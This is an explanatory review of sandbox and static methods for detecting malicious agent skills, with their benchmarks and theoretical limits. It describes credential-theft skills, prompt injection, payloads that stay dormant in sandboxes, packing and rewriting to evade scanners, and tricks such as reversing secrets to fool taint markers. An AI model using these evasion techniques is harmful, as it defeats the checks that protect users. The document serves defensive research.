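SkillDetonate uses the recorded system calls to track marked data between files and processes. A process that reads marked data becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. Any process that reads one of those files becomes marked in turn. SkillDetonate identifies each file by its inode, an internal number that stays the same if the file is renamed. It doesn't inspect file contents, so compressing or encrypting them doesn't interrupt the tracking.

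SkillDetonate also labels individual values within a single program, in case a script reads a secret, encodes it and sends it without starting another process.

The language model receives only a marker, such as #data1, in place of the secret. If it later writes a command containing #data1, that part of the command must have come from the sensitive file.

Tracking the marker through the model closes the gap described earlier between the agent reading a key and writing a command that sends it, because the marker is visible at both steps.

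SkillDetonate checks the recorded behaviour against two policies. The confidentiality policy forbids marked data from reaching any server that is not on the allowlist. The integrity policy treats the skill as untrustworthy. Once the agent has read the skill, the skill may cause writes only in permitted folders, such as its own, and may not install, download or run programs from untrusted sources. The project-init skill, whose setup script changes Claude Code's settings, should break the integrity policy even though it steals nothing at first.

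### The credential theft, from recording to verdict

The theft of Amazon login keys recorded earlier would lead to a verdict as follows:

1. The agent follows SKILL.md and starts the script, which starts curl.
2. Curl opens the file of login keys. The file is on the sensitive list, so curl receives #data1, and SkillDetonate marks the curl process.
3. Curl connects to 203.0.113.7 and sends its message.
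4. The address is not on the allowlist, so SkillDetonate reports a breach of confidentiality and classifies the skill as malicious.

The attacker might try to hide the theft by compressing the keys first. The compression program would read #data1 and write a compressed file in the skill's folder. The text "#data1" would not be readable in that file, but the file would still be marked because a marked process wrote it. Curl would become marked when it read the file, and the verdict would be the same.

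By contrast, a skill that opened the keys and separately downloaded a weather forecast in another process would not break the confidentiality policy. When Ji and colleagues removed the markers and judged skills by their individual actions instead, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

### What the markers can get wrong

SkillDetonate classifies a skill as malicious if secret data goes to the wrong place or the skill changes something it shouldn't, regardless of the agent's opinion of the skill. This criterion is closer to the everyday meaning of theft than a rule against opening a file, but it still depends on the tester's lists.

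Suppose a legitimate skill keeps its API key for a small online service in an .env file. It reads the key and sends it to the service to log in. If the service's server isn't on the allowlist, the confidentiality policy forbids this flow. SkillDetonate can't determine that the key belongs to the server that receives it.

The chain between processes can also connect unrelated things. If a program reads a login key and later writes an ordinary log file, the log is marked as well, even if the log contains nothing secret. Sending that log to a support service would then look like a leak.

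The markers may miss other secrets. Programs often receive passwords through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Li and colleagues note that reading these variables leaves no trace of file access, so a marker that replaces file contents won't label them. A tester could put fake passwords in these variables too, but would need another way to track them.

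The model is probably the weakest part of this method, because Ji and colleagues rely on it to repeat the marker in its output. A malicious instruction could tell the model to spell the file's contents backwards before sending them. The marker "#data1" would then appear as "1atad#", and a search for the original would miss it.

### Instructions that appear during the run

For their tests, Ji and colleagues built skills whose real instructions appear only during the run. The visible SKILL.md tells the agent to run a small decoding script and then follow WORKFLOW.md, which doesn't exist yet. The script creates WORKFLOW.md by unpacking the original malicious instructions from an unreadable file.

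SkillDetonate counts every file created in the skill's folder during the run as part of the skill, even if one process writes it and another reads it. It recognises new instructions by their file extension, such as .md, and the agent follows them in the same session. A packed version of the credential theft would then make the same system calls as the original and receive the same verdict.

This depends on recognising the new file as instructions. An attacker could give the file an unusual extension and rely on the agent to open it unprompted, as some agents would. A smaller risk is that a harmless skill might save a report in its own folder as an .md file. The sandboxed agent would then receive the report as instructions, whereas a user's agent would not.

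### Comparing runs with and without the skill

The detector in *SkillSentry* tries more directly to work out what a skill ought to do. It starts by writing a capability contract, a list of the resources, actions, targets and outputs that the advertised task requires. A language model infers the contract from the skill's description, the user's input and the rules of the organisation using the skill. The skill can't widen the contract by requesting permissions that the task doesn't need.

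SkillSentry then searches the skill's files for behaviour that might go beyond the contract. For each suspected behaviour, it writes a test plan that specifies what might trigger it, what effect to expect, why that effect may break the contract and what evidence would show that it happened. A reviewing model discards any plan that the skill's files don't support.

Next, SkillSentry prepares two environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task requires. The other is identical except for a decoy, a fake resource that the task doesn't need but the suspected payload would use. If the code looks for a certain password file, SkillSentry adds that file and little else. If the test reveals that something else is missing, such as a folder, SkillSentry can add it in the next attempt.

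It runs the task in both environments, with and without the skill. All four runs use the same agent and time budget, and each pair in the same environment starts from the same state. A hypothetical skill for formatting documents might produce these results:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment | The agent formats the document | The agent formats the document and runs the skill's style checker |
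| Environment with a fake login token | The agent formats the document | The agent formats the document, runs the style checker and uploads the token |

Subtracting the left column from the right removes everything the agent would have done anyway. This leaves only the style checker in the environment without the decoy, and both the style checker and the upload in the environment with it, which shows that the decoy triggered the upload. The contract covers checking a document's style but not uploading a token.

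For a guilty verdict, a verifying model must find that the effect occurred only with the skill, that it was completed, and that something in the skill's files explains it. Touching a decoy is not enough by itself. Failed commands don't count, and neither does the agent's claim to have done something. In less clear-cut cases, a further review checks whether the advertised task might need the effect. This review can only be used to clear a skill.

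SkillSentry returns UNSAFE if at least one effect meets all these conditions. It returns NO VERIFIED VIOLATION only if every required test was completed and none found such an effect. It returns UNRESOLVED if a test never reached the behaviour it was meant to examine. UNRESOLVED is a sensible addition because many detectors would report the skill as safe in that case. Whoever receives the verdict still has to decide whether to block the skill, test it again or ask a person.

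### The Oura Briefing case

*SkillSentry* illustrates the method with a skill called oura-briefing. Its cleanup script deletes everything in two temporary locations without checking for confirmation, although according to the skill's documentation it deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. A scanner that read the files relied on the documentation and rated the skill normal, with a confidence of 0.95.

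SkillSentry put fake files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming any deletion. With the skill enabled, the script opened two of the fake files and deleted files from the folder. Without the skill, the files stayed untouched. A repeat test gave the same result, and SkillSentry classified the skill as malicious.

The test shows that the documentation is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of malice. The script deletes temporary files in folders that appear to belong to the skill, and a careless programmer who forgot the confirmation step would have produced the same trace. SkillSentry measures whether a skill does more than its advertised task requires. That is useful to know before installing it, but "malicious" is a strong word for the result.

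Another case shows the benefit of judging each action against a contract. The EmotionWise skill sends text to an online service and returns scores for the emotions in it. SkillSentry accepted the connection to the service because the task requires it, but flagged the skill for also reading local files and credentials and running two shell commands. None of these actions happened without the skill. However, the published account doesn't identify the credentials, and a skill of this kind may well need to read its own key.

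### Where the comparison can fail

*SkillSentry* reports that interpreting the contract is the stage most sensitive to the choice of language model. The skill's author also has some influence over the contract, because they choose what the skill advertises, although a skill can't demand extra permissions. For example, describing a skill as a tool for synchronising settings between computers can make uploading settings seem justified, even though some of them contain passwords.

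The comparison also assumes that the skill caused the difference between two runs. Agents vary from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, as in the bibliography task, so a run with the skill could contain an unusual command by chance. Repeating the test reduces the risk of wrongly attributing such a command to the skill, as does the requirement that the skill's files explain the effect.

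That requirement has a drawback, because SkillSentry plans its tests by reading the files. If the reading model misses a well-hidden payload, SkillSentry won't prepare the decoy needed to trigger it, though an ordinary run may still set off the payload. The result also depends on the quality of the simulation, because a language model simulates part of the environment.

Finally, an effect counts only if it is completed. If the attacker's server is offline during the test, an attempted theft fails and may not lead to an UNSAFE verdict, although a human investigator would learn nearly as much from the attempt as from a successful theft.

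### Scoring actions that never happened

Truong-Le and colleagues have to count attempts because their cautious prompt tells the agent to skip dangerous steps. Most attacks that succeed on a normal agent would appear in their records as refusals. Their detector therefore distinguishes between actions the agent carried out, actions it blocked and actions it only talked about.

If the agent writes that it refused to send credentials to a server, that doesn't show that anything was sent, and the agent may even have invented the danger. The detector therefore looks for the source of the statement. An instruction in SKILL.md to send credentials is evidence against the skill, whether or not the agent obeyed it. If the only source is the agent's own commentary, the statement is weak evidence. A skill also shouldn't lose points for mentioning an attack in order to warn against it.

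The detector looks for combinations of events that suggest an attack, such as downloading a file, making it executable and running it. Each such pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The detector multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence and then applies a limit:

| Evidence for the pattern | Factor | Limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's commentary, with no concrete source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
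| A weak supporting sign, not observed in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| An intention that was not carried out, with too little support | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| An intention found in the skill's text, commands or code | 0.70 | None |
| A clearly dangerous step found in the skill, which the agent blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| An action observed in the run | 1.00 | None |
| An observed action that several recordings confirm | 1.15 | None |

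No pattern can score more than 100, and some directly observed attacks score 100 automatically. The detector then combines the patterns:

score = min(100, strongest + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent pieces of evidence point to the skill. It doesn't apply if the recordings show malicious behaviour directly.

Take a hypothetical skill with three patterns. SKILL.md tells the agent to download and run an unknown program, which the agent blocks. This is of high severity and scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. The skill also recommends software from an untrusted website, a pattern of medium severity with a source in the text, which scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. Finally, the agent remarks that the skill might leak data but cites nothing. This is of low severity and scores 40 × 0.45 = 18. With a bonus of 5, the total is:

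85 + 0.1 × (49 + 18) + 5 = 96.7

The threshold for a malicious score is 35, so this skill is far above it. The strongest pattern supplies most of the total, which prevents a long list of minor oddities from outweighing one serious act. The limits reduce the score for a vague accusation of a severe attack from 100 × 0.45 = 45, which would exceed the threshold by itself, to 25. A dangerous step that the agent blocked scores at least 85, so the cautious prompt reduces detection little at this stage.

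The score looks more exact than it is. Truong-Le and colleagues describe it as a rule of thumb rather than a probability, and they didn't test how the results would change with different factors, limits or bonuses.

### A language model as the final judge

A group of language models investigates the skill, using the score, the findings from a scan of its files and published reports of earlier attacks. One model plans the investigation and gives tasks to smaller models. Another, the evaluator, delivers the verdict and has to support it by citing the skill's files or the recordings. If the evidence is unclear, the evaluator can request more, and after three rounds without a decision the case goes to a person.

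A high score can end the investigation early. A skill called evm-blockchain-monitor scored 100, which exceeded the threshold, so the detector classified it as malicious. Its instructions sent data labelled "telemetry" to a bare IP address, then downloaded an archive from the chat service Discord and ran the installer inside.

This method defines intent more broadly than the others described here. It checks whether the skill's stated purpose explains both what the skill asks for and what happened in the run. In principle, it could detect that a skill is sending an API key to the service the key belongs to, which neither AgentSpy's rules nor SkillDetonate's markers can do without a suitable allowlist.

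The evaluator wrongly called the research-lookup skill malware and gave it a final score of 92. The skill had scored 27.5, below the threshold, which is what two weak patterns with the maximum of 25 points each would produce (25 + 0.1 × 25). The report also contradicts itself, since one finding, with a confidence of 100, describes the installation command as benign, while another, with a confidence of 92, cites the same command as a remote code execution danger. A third finding describes the use of the API key as data theft, although the lines it cites show the key going to OpenRouter.

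A skill's author may also be able to manipulate a model that reads the skill's text, for example by including a convincing explanation for a suspicious upload or even instructions addressed to the evaluator. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills designed to fool their detector. They also judged each skill only once, so it is unclear how often a second attempt would give a different verdict.

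The citations make mistakes easier to correct. Anyone who read the lines cited against research-lookup could see where the key was going. But nobody had to read them, because the detector refers a case to a human only when it can't reach a verdict, and it had reached one for research-lookup.

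## Why running a skill is harder than reading it

A skill's files are the same for everyone who reads them, but every sandbox verdict depends on a trace, which records only what one agent did with one task in one environment. Better engineering can reduce some of the problems caused by relying on a trace, but others come from mathematical limits on what any detector can determine.

### Reading and running compared

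| | Static scanning | Test run |
|---|---|---|
| Time per skill | About 21 seconds | About 153 seconds |
| Repeating the test | Fixed rules give the same result | The agent may act differently |
| Coverage | Can include every shipped file | Only the behaviour that the run brings about |
| Code downloaded or unpacked later | Invisible | Visible, if the run gets that far |
| Meaning of a clean result | Nothing in the files looked suspicious | Nothing harmful happened this time |

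The times come from Ji and colleagues, who compared SkillDetonate with a Cisco scanner that combines rules with a language model. SkillDetonate also used about two and a half times as many tokens as the Cisco scanner, while a scanner that only applies rules uses none.

Truong-Le and colleagues score traces by fixed rules, but a second run of the same test can still produce a different trace and therefore a different result.

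Scanners can cover more of a skill than a test run can, but all nine that Ji and colleagues surveyed skip something, such as certain folders or file types, to save money and avoid false alarms. A developer could make a scanner check what it skips, although this would be more expensive and cause more false alarms, whereas no setting makes a test run reach every behaviour.

A clean result is also easy to misread. Zhao and colleagues, who use test runs to check suspicions raised by a scan, record a run as inconclusive if the agent refuses, the time runs out, the recording is incomplete or the run never reaches the suspicious code. This verdict is much like SkillSentry's UNRESOLVED.

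### No detector can be right about every program

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that perfect virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. A virus, in his sense, is a program that infects other programs by adding a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. The argument by Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, takes a few steps:

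1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D, which correctly classifies every program as a virus or not.
2. An attacker writes a program that contains D and runs D on the program itself.
3. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects others. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. D makes a mistake either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

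The same argument applies if the program steals passwords instead of infecting files. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the limit to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents, using the example of whether an agent uses only approved services.

The contradiction above also holds regardless of whether D reads the program, runs it or does both. Cohen added a separate argument about detection by behaviour. Under his definition, a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so an observer would have to recognise the dangerous inputs by their appearance, which he had already shown to be undecidable. Unlike the contradiction, this argument depends on a definition that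 counts an ordinary compiler as a virus.

A real test run has a time limit, so it always ends with an answer. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider therefore class such a test as static analysis in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), even though it runs the program. The test avoids undecidability by checking only whether the program does harm within a certain number of steps.

Even finding out whether a program always stops within a fixed number of steps can be impractical. Hamlen and colleagues show that a tester could do this for a limit of 100 steps by trying every input of 100 symbols. With only two possible symbols, that would take 2^100 runs, or about 10^30.

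Cohen's self-contradictory program also becomes less exotic when D is a test with a time limit, because the program effectively just waits for the test to end before attacking. The copy of D inside the program uses up all the available time, so the outer test records no harm and reports a clean result.

These results don't predict how often a detector will fail on real skills. Cohen noted that any given virus can be detected by some scheme, even though every scheme can be evaded by some virus. He suggested accepting some false positives and false negatives to catch most viruses. A marketplace could also enforce a stricter rule that is easy to check, such as a ban on scripts, but it would lose many useful skills. *Intent-Driven Computing* calls the gap between what safety systems promise and what they can prove a mathematical consequence rather than an engineering shortcoming. That is true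 of perfect detection, but the misses researchers have measured so far have more ordinary causes, such as an agent that reads a malicious instruction and doesn't follow it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful material for a language model can take an impractical amount of computation. The argument relies partly on time-lock puzzles, which cannot be solved in less than a preset amount of time. The paper is not about skill sandboxes, but a short sandbox test has a similar disadvantage when the skill can run for much longer.

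### What a single recording can establish

Even with unlimited time, one trace cannot settle every question about a skill. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. A monitor of this kind knows only what has happened so far in the current execution. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

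- An observer can judge each execution separately. The program obeys the rule if every possible execution passes the same test.
- No later step can make up for a violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this type, called safety properties, state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send. AgentSpy's rule against opening private keys is simpler still, because the monitor doesn't need to track earlier actions.

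Information flow in general fails the first condition. A secret flows into a message if a different secret would have led to a different message, so whether it does depends on executions that didn't happen. Suppose a script reads a four-digit PIN ending in 7 and then sends the number 7 to an outside server. The script has leaked a digit if it sends the last digit of any PIN it reads, but nothing if it always sends 7, and the trace can be identical in both cases.

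Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, as Schneider points out. Forbidding all messages after a script reads a file would stop the leak, but also the harmless script. SkillDetonate's confidentiality policy is less strict, because it forbids only flows from listed files to unlisted servers. But its tracking between processes would still flag both versions of the PIN script, or neither version if the tester had left the PIN file off the list.

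A tester can partly overcome this limit by comparing several runs. If the PIN ended in 3 instead, the leaking script would send 3 and the harmless one would still send 7. *SkillSentry* makes a related comparison by running each task with and without the skill. However, an agent's messages can also differ by chance. Comparisons can reveal a leak, but no finite number of them can rule one out, because the script might leak only PINs that begin with 9.

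Preventing a leak is sometimes easier than detecting one. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. No execution monitor can enforce this rule, but a system can enforce it by changing the program so that its lists of files always omit the secret one. The system never has to determine whether the program would have misused the file. This is a good argument for confining a skill, though confinement doesn't determine whether the skill is malicious.

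*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refined Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction matters less in a sandbox than on a user's laptop, because the sandbox's secrets are fake and the tester can often let a theft go ahead.

Hamlen and colleagues prove that, for the rules a monitor can enforce, a search through a program's possible executions will eventually find a violation if there is one, but may never end if there is none. This means that no number of clean runs is guaranteed to show that a skill is safe, even though one recorded theft is enough to reject it.

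### How much repeated runs help

Clean runs are still evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much. If a payload fires in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

| Chance of firing in each run | Missed after 1 run | After 5 runs | After 10 runs | After 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
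| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

Running a skill repeatedly works well against a payload that fires fairly often. If the payload has a 30% chance of firing on each run, nine runs give a better than 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would take 23 minutes at SkillDetonate's average speed. If it has a 1% chance of firing, reaching the same 95% takes 299 runs, or nearly 13 hours for one skill.

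A tester doesn't know p, but can work backwards from the clean runs. The largest p that would still produce n clean runs at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p, the probability that a payload fires in a given run, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten clean runs put the limit at about 30% (26% without the approximation), and 300 put it at 1%. Even 1% is a lot for a popular skill, since a payload with that rate would fire about ten times in a thousand uses.

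Independence between runs is a strong assumption. Suppose a payload fires in 60% of runs on half of the suitable tasks and never on the other half, an average of 30%. Ten runs with a new random task each time would miss it about 3% of the time, while ten runs of one randomly chosen task would miss it about 50% of the time. A tester should therefore vary the task, and preferably the model and environment too, instead of repeating one run.

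Both formulas fail if the attacker controls the trigger. They require the test runs to be a fair sample of ordinary use, but a skill's author can try to make the payload fire for users and never in a sandbox. If this works, p is 0 in the sandbox and (1 − 0)^n is 1 however large n is, so a thousand clean runs would be no better evidence of safety than one. The rule of three still gives a correct limit for the sandbox, but that limit doesn't apply to users' computers.

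### How malware researchers met the same problem

Researchers who ran ordinary malware in sandboxes faced such triggers long before agent skills existed. Some programs recognised analysis systems and behaved harmlessly in them. Sandbox developers fixed each weakness as they learned of it, and malware authors found others.

Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, looked for changes in malware's behaviour between sandboxes instead of the tricks that caused them. They ran more than 1,500 samples several times in each of four sandboxes, and over 400 behaved in meaningfully different ways in at least one of them. Some of these differences came from the software installed in the sandboxes, which had accidentally hidden malicious behaviour, and not from attempts to evade detection.

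Around a quarter of the samples also made different lasting changes from one run to the next in the same sandbox, so the researchers had to measure this variation before they could attribute a difference to the environment. Skill testers need such a baseline even more, because the agent adds further variation.

Another approach was to remove the signs of a sandbox. Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014), in *BareCloud*, ran malware on physical computers with no virtual machine or monitoring software. They compared the results with those from three ordinary sandboxes and classified 5,835 of 110,005 samples as evasive. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical machines but not in any of the three sandboxes.

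The true number was probably higher, because Kirat and colleagues used a strict threshold that had caught only 40% of the evasive samples in a smaller test, though with no false alarms. But they had also chosen some samples for showing little activity in one of the sandboxes, so the 5% isn't an estimate for all malware.

Kirat and colleagues ran programs on bare metal with no recorder inside the machine, so they could see only network traffic and changes to the disk, not which process had caused them. They also couldn't speed up a program that waited before acting, and a determined attacker might still recognise their particular machines.

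Forced execution goes further by making a program take branches it would normally skip, such as one that runs only if a certain file exists. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that does this, supplying random values for missing inputs and repairing memory errors that would otherwise crash the program. In one malware sample, 800 forced runs over about five hours revealed functions that earlier analysts had missed, including one that deleted every file on the disk. The attacker's server that normally sent the commands for these functions was no longer active.

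X-Force ran programs 473 times more slowly, on average, than the instrumentation tool it was built on. It can also force combinations of events that could not happen in a real run. For example, a legitimate cleanup script might delete a folder only after the user confirms. If a tester forces that branch, the script deletes the folder without confirmation and looks as careless as oura-briefing.

*PyFEX* (2026) brings forced execution to Python. At a branch, it starts a second process to follow both sides, and it does the same for code that the program unpacks while running. This could help with payloads in a skill's Python scripts, provided that something starts the script.

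### When part of the program is prose

A skill's payload is hard to trigger in a sandbox because a language model often decides whether to run it. In a script, a condition is an identifiable instruction with two outcomes, and a tool can force either one. A skill's condition may be a sentence such as "if the client seems important, prepare the full report". The model decides what counts as important and may ignore the sentence, so a tool has no complete list of branches to test.

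Even with a list of conditions, the number of combinations would be a problem. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and SkillDetonate would need almost two days to test them all at its average speed. Peng and colleagues keep their search manageable by forcing only a few branches in each run, and a skill tester could do something similar.

Ji and colleagues propose a "force-execution agent", a model trained to carry out every branch of a skill's instructions, including those an ordinary agent would decline. It would help with payloads that the agent reads but doesn't act on, but it would probably have a worse version of forced execution's false-alarm problem. If a skill says to delete an account's files when the user asks, a forced agent might delete them without being asked. The tester would then have to work out whether the skill or the forcing caused the deletion.

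The model gives an attacker another way to make a skill's behaviour depend on its environment. Ordinary malware needs code to recognise a sandbox, but a skill's instructions can leave that judgement to the agent. The attacker can also use the instructions to try to persuade the agent to stop the test or skip the harmful part. Ji and colleagues recommend more realistic and varied sandboxes, imitation online services, and repeated runs with differently worded tasks. These measures make a hidden payload more likely to fire, but testers still don't know how likely that is when the skill's author is trying to keep the probability at zero.

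Static scanning can help direct the search. If a scan finds a suspicious instruction that applies only to invoices, the tester can give the agent an invoice instead of hoping that a random task involves one. Zhao and colleagues already connect the two methods this way, comparing what happens in the run with the data path that the scan predicted. Like SkillSentry's test plans, this approach works only if the scan finds something to test.

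## Attack tests of scanners that only read the files

Scanners that only read a skill's files give mixed results on ordinary malicious skills, and most miss malicious skills that an attacker has disguised. Disguise works less well against scanners that use language models to analyze the meaning of the files than against those that use fixed rules.

### Results on ordinary malicious skills

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on the 3,944 malicious skills in MalSkillBench, about four-fifths of which their own software had generated. They also ran them on 4,000 benign skills, chosen from the most downloaded on ClawHub. Seven of the configurations show the range of results:

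| Scanner | Method | Recall | Benign skills wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 | 88.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 85.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 80.7% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 67.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 49.0% |
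| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 43.8% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 35.5% |

The three configurations in the table that use a language model caught at least 86% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 16% to 37% of the benign ones. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, Sentry's scanner would catch 98 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 2,300 benign ones, while VirusTotal would catch 22 and wrongly flag about 10. The test may understate VirusTotal's false-positive rate, because all the benign skills had passed ClawHub's screening, and *After the Party* (2026), an analysis of the OpenClaw skill ecosystem, lists VirusTotal among ClawHub's scanners.

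Attacks written as instructions were harder to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 99% of the code attacks and 75% of the prompt injections. It flagged only 36% of the skills that plant biased or false content in the agent's answers. Sentry's full mode was the exception. It caught nearly 98% of prompt injections.

Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built for related jobs, some to detect malware in ordinary software packages and others to detect prompt injections. One prompt-injection detector, Attention Tracker, flagged all 7,944 skills and still had an F1 of 66.4%, almost twice VirusTotal's. Pairing a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector didn't help much. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs with the highest recall also flagged nearly all the benign skills. When both tools had to flag a skill, the few pairs that kept a high recall still flagged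 at least 80% of the benign skills. Neither kind of tool checks whether a skill's code and instructions suit its advertised task.

### Rankings that depend on the test

Counting only the 703 malicious skills found in the wild changes the ranking sharply. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, and AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74.0%. Of the results that Guo and colleagues highlight, only Cisco's scanner with a model is higher than VirusTotal, at 98.2%. Most of the wild skills get the user or agent to install a separate malicious program, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware this way but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly.

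Both rankings have limits. The wild skills show how a scanner would have done against only a few recent campaigns. The generated skills cover many more kinds of attack, but a single language model wrote them, so they may share a style that real attackers don't have.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences between collections matter. They merged public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills and trained three simple text classifiers on part of it. On a random sample of the remaining skills, the best classifier had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills) of 0.93. On skills from collections not used in training, it scored 0.67. It detected 802 of 839 malicious skills but also flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. The classifier had apparently learned what benign skills look like in particular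 collections and flagged skills that looked unfamiliar.

Even the same scanner can look very different from one test to the next. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Cisco's scanner was among them, and three other groups have also tested it without its language model:

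| Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36% | 12% |
| Guo and colleagues | 36% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Much of this variation probably comes from how the researchers used the scanner. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked only if the scanner reported a problem of high or critical severity. For some scanners, Truong-Le and colleagues compared the number of alerts with a threshold chosen on other skills. A low threshold would explain both the high recall and the many false alarms. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only the main instruction text, so the scanners couldn't find a payload in a script. Their figure is weak evidence of how the Cisco scanner performs on complete packages.

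The choice of language model also affects how well a scanner works. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Skill-Scanner had a recall of 98% with GPT-5.4 and 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Truong-Le and colleagues found that adding a small model to Cisco's scanner lowered its recall from 91% to 85% and raised false alarms from 33 to 40 on 60 benign skills.

The same model can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran four scanners three times each with the same model and settings. On one set of skills from public registries, AI-Infra-Guard's verdicts differed between runs for 64% of the skills, and those of Cisco's scanner for 16%. Overall F1 scores changed much less, because many of the differences cancelled out. The differences still matter to a marketplace, because a malicious author whose skill is rejected could submit it again and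 hope for a different verdict.

Scanners also disagree. *After the Party* compares the verdicts of ClawHub's three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three agreed on only 446.

### Mistakes in reading and in judgement

Yang and colleagues reviewed the scanners' mistakes by hand. The largest group of false alarms, 36% of the findings they examined, concerned access to credentials or to settings and data on the user's computer. Nearly half of these involved a skill using an online service normally. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, for sending its API key to the company that issued it.

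*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports the same problem. A scan of the library produced 34 critical findings, 28 of them from three rules that fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and contacts a server. The library's maintainers regard this pattern as a systematic false alarm. They have an interest in saying so, but legitimate skills often read environment variables and contact servers.

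When scanners that used only rules missed an attack, it was mostly because they failed to notice the payload. Scanners with a language model more often noticed it but let the skill through anyway, which accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses. One of these scanners, skill-vetter, is an agent skill that guides a programming agent through a review of another skill's files. It found the malicious command that project-init adds to Claude Code's settings, but instead of rejecting the skill, it advised the user to remove the command or check the code it downloads.

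Developers of scanners that combine rules with a model have to decide whether the model may overrule the rules. In Cisco's scanner it can't, so the model can add false alarms but not remove any. In tests by Yang and colleagues, adding the model raised the false-positive rate from 12% to between 17% and 18%, and recall from 36% to at least 88%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector lets its model discard findings. With one model, this cut the false-positive rate from 17% to 7%. But in 109 cases across the three models tested, the version with a model let through a malicious skill that the rules alone would have blocked.

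### Skills disguised to pass a scanner

All of these results come from skills whose authors may never have tried to fool the scanner. Ji and colleagues built SkillCloak, a program to test what happens when authors do try. The team assumed that the attacker can read the scanner's rules and prompts and rescan a skill after every change. This is realistic for open-source scanners, which anyone can download and run in private.

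The tests started with 1,613 skills from ClawHub that matched published lists of malicious publishers, names and files. These skills were then disguised in two ways. Rewriting changes or rearranges the text that a scanner looks for without changing what the skill makes the agent do. Packing hides the original skill in a part of the package that the scanner doesn't read and restores it when the agent uses the skill.

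Ji and colleagues tested the disguises on eight scanners. Six rely mainly on rules and scanned the whole collection. The other two, Cisco's scanner and Nova, rely more on a language model and scanned a random 100 skills to save computing time. A disguise counted as successful only if the scanner flagged the original skill but passed the disguised one, and the disguised skill still contained the details its payload needed, such as the attacker's server address. A skill passed a rule-based scanner only if it triggered no warnings, which is a stricter test than an attacker would face at a marketplace that accepts skills with minor warnings.

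Packing got at least 96% of the flagged skills past each of the six rule-based scanners, and more than 90% past the other two. Rewriting succeeded over 80% of the time on five of the six and 68% of the time on the sixth, Vigile. Rewriting also got 96% of the flagged skills past Cisco's scanner.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this collection are unreliable because they come partly from earlier detectors. This matters less here than in a test of recall, because even if some of the skills were harmless, the scanners had flagged them and then passed a version meant to do the same thing.

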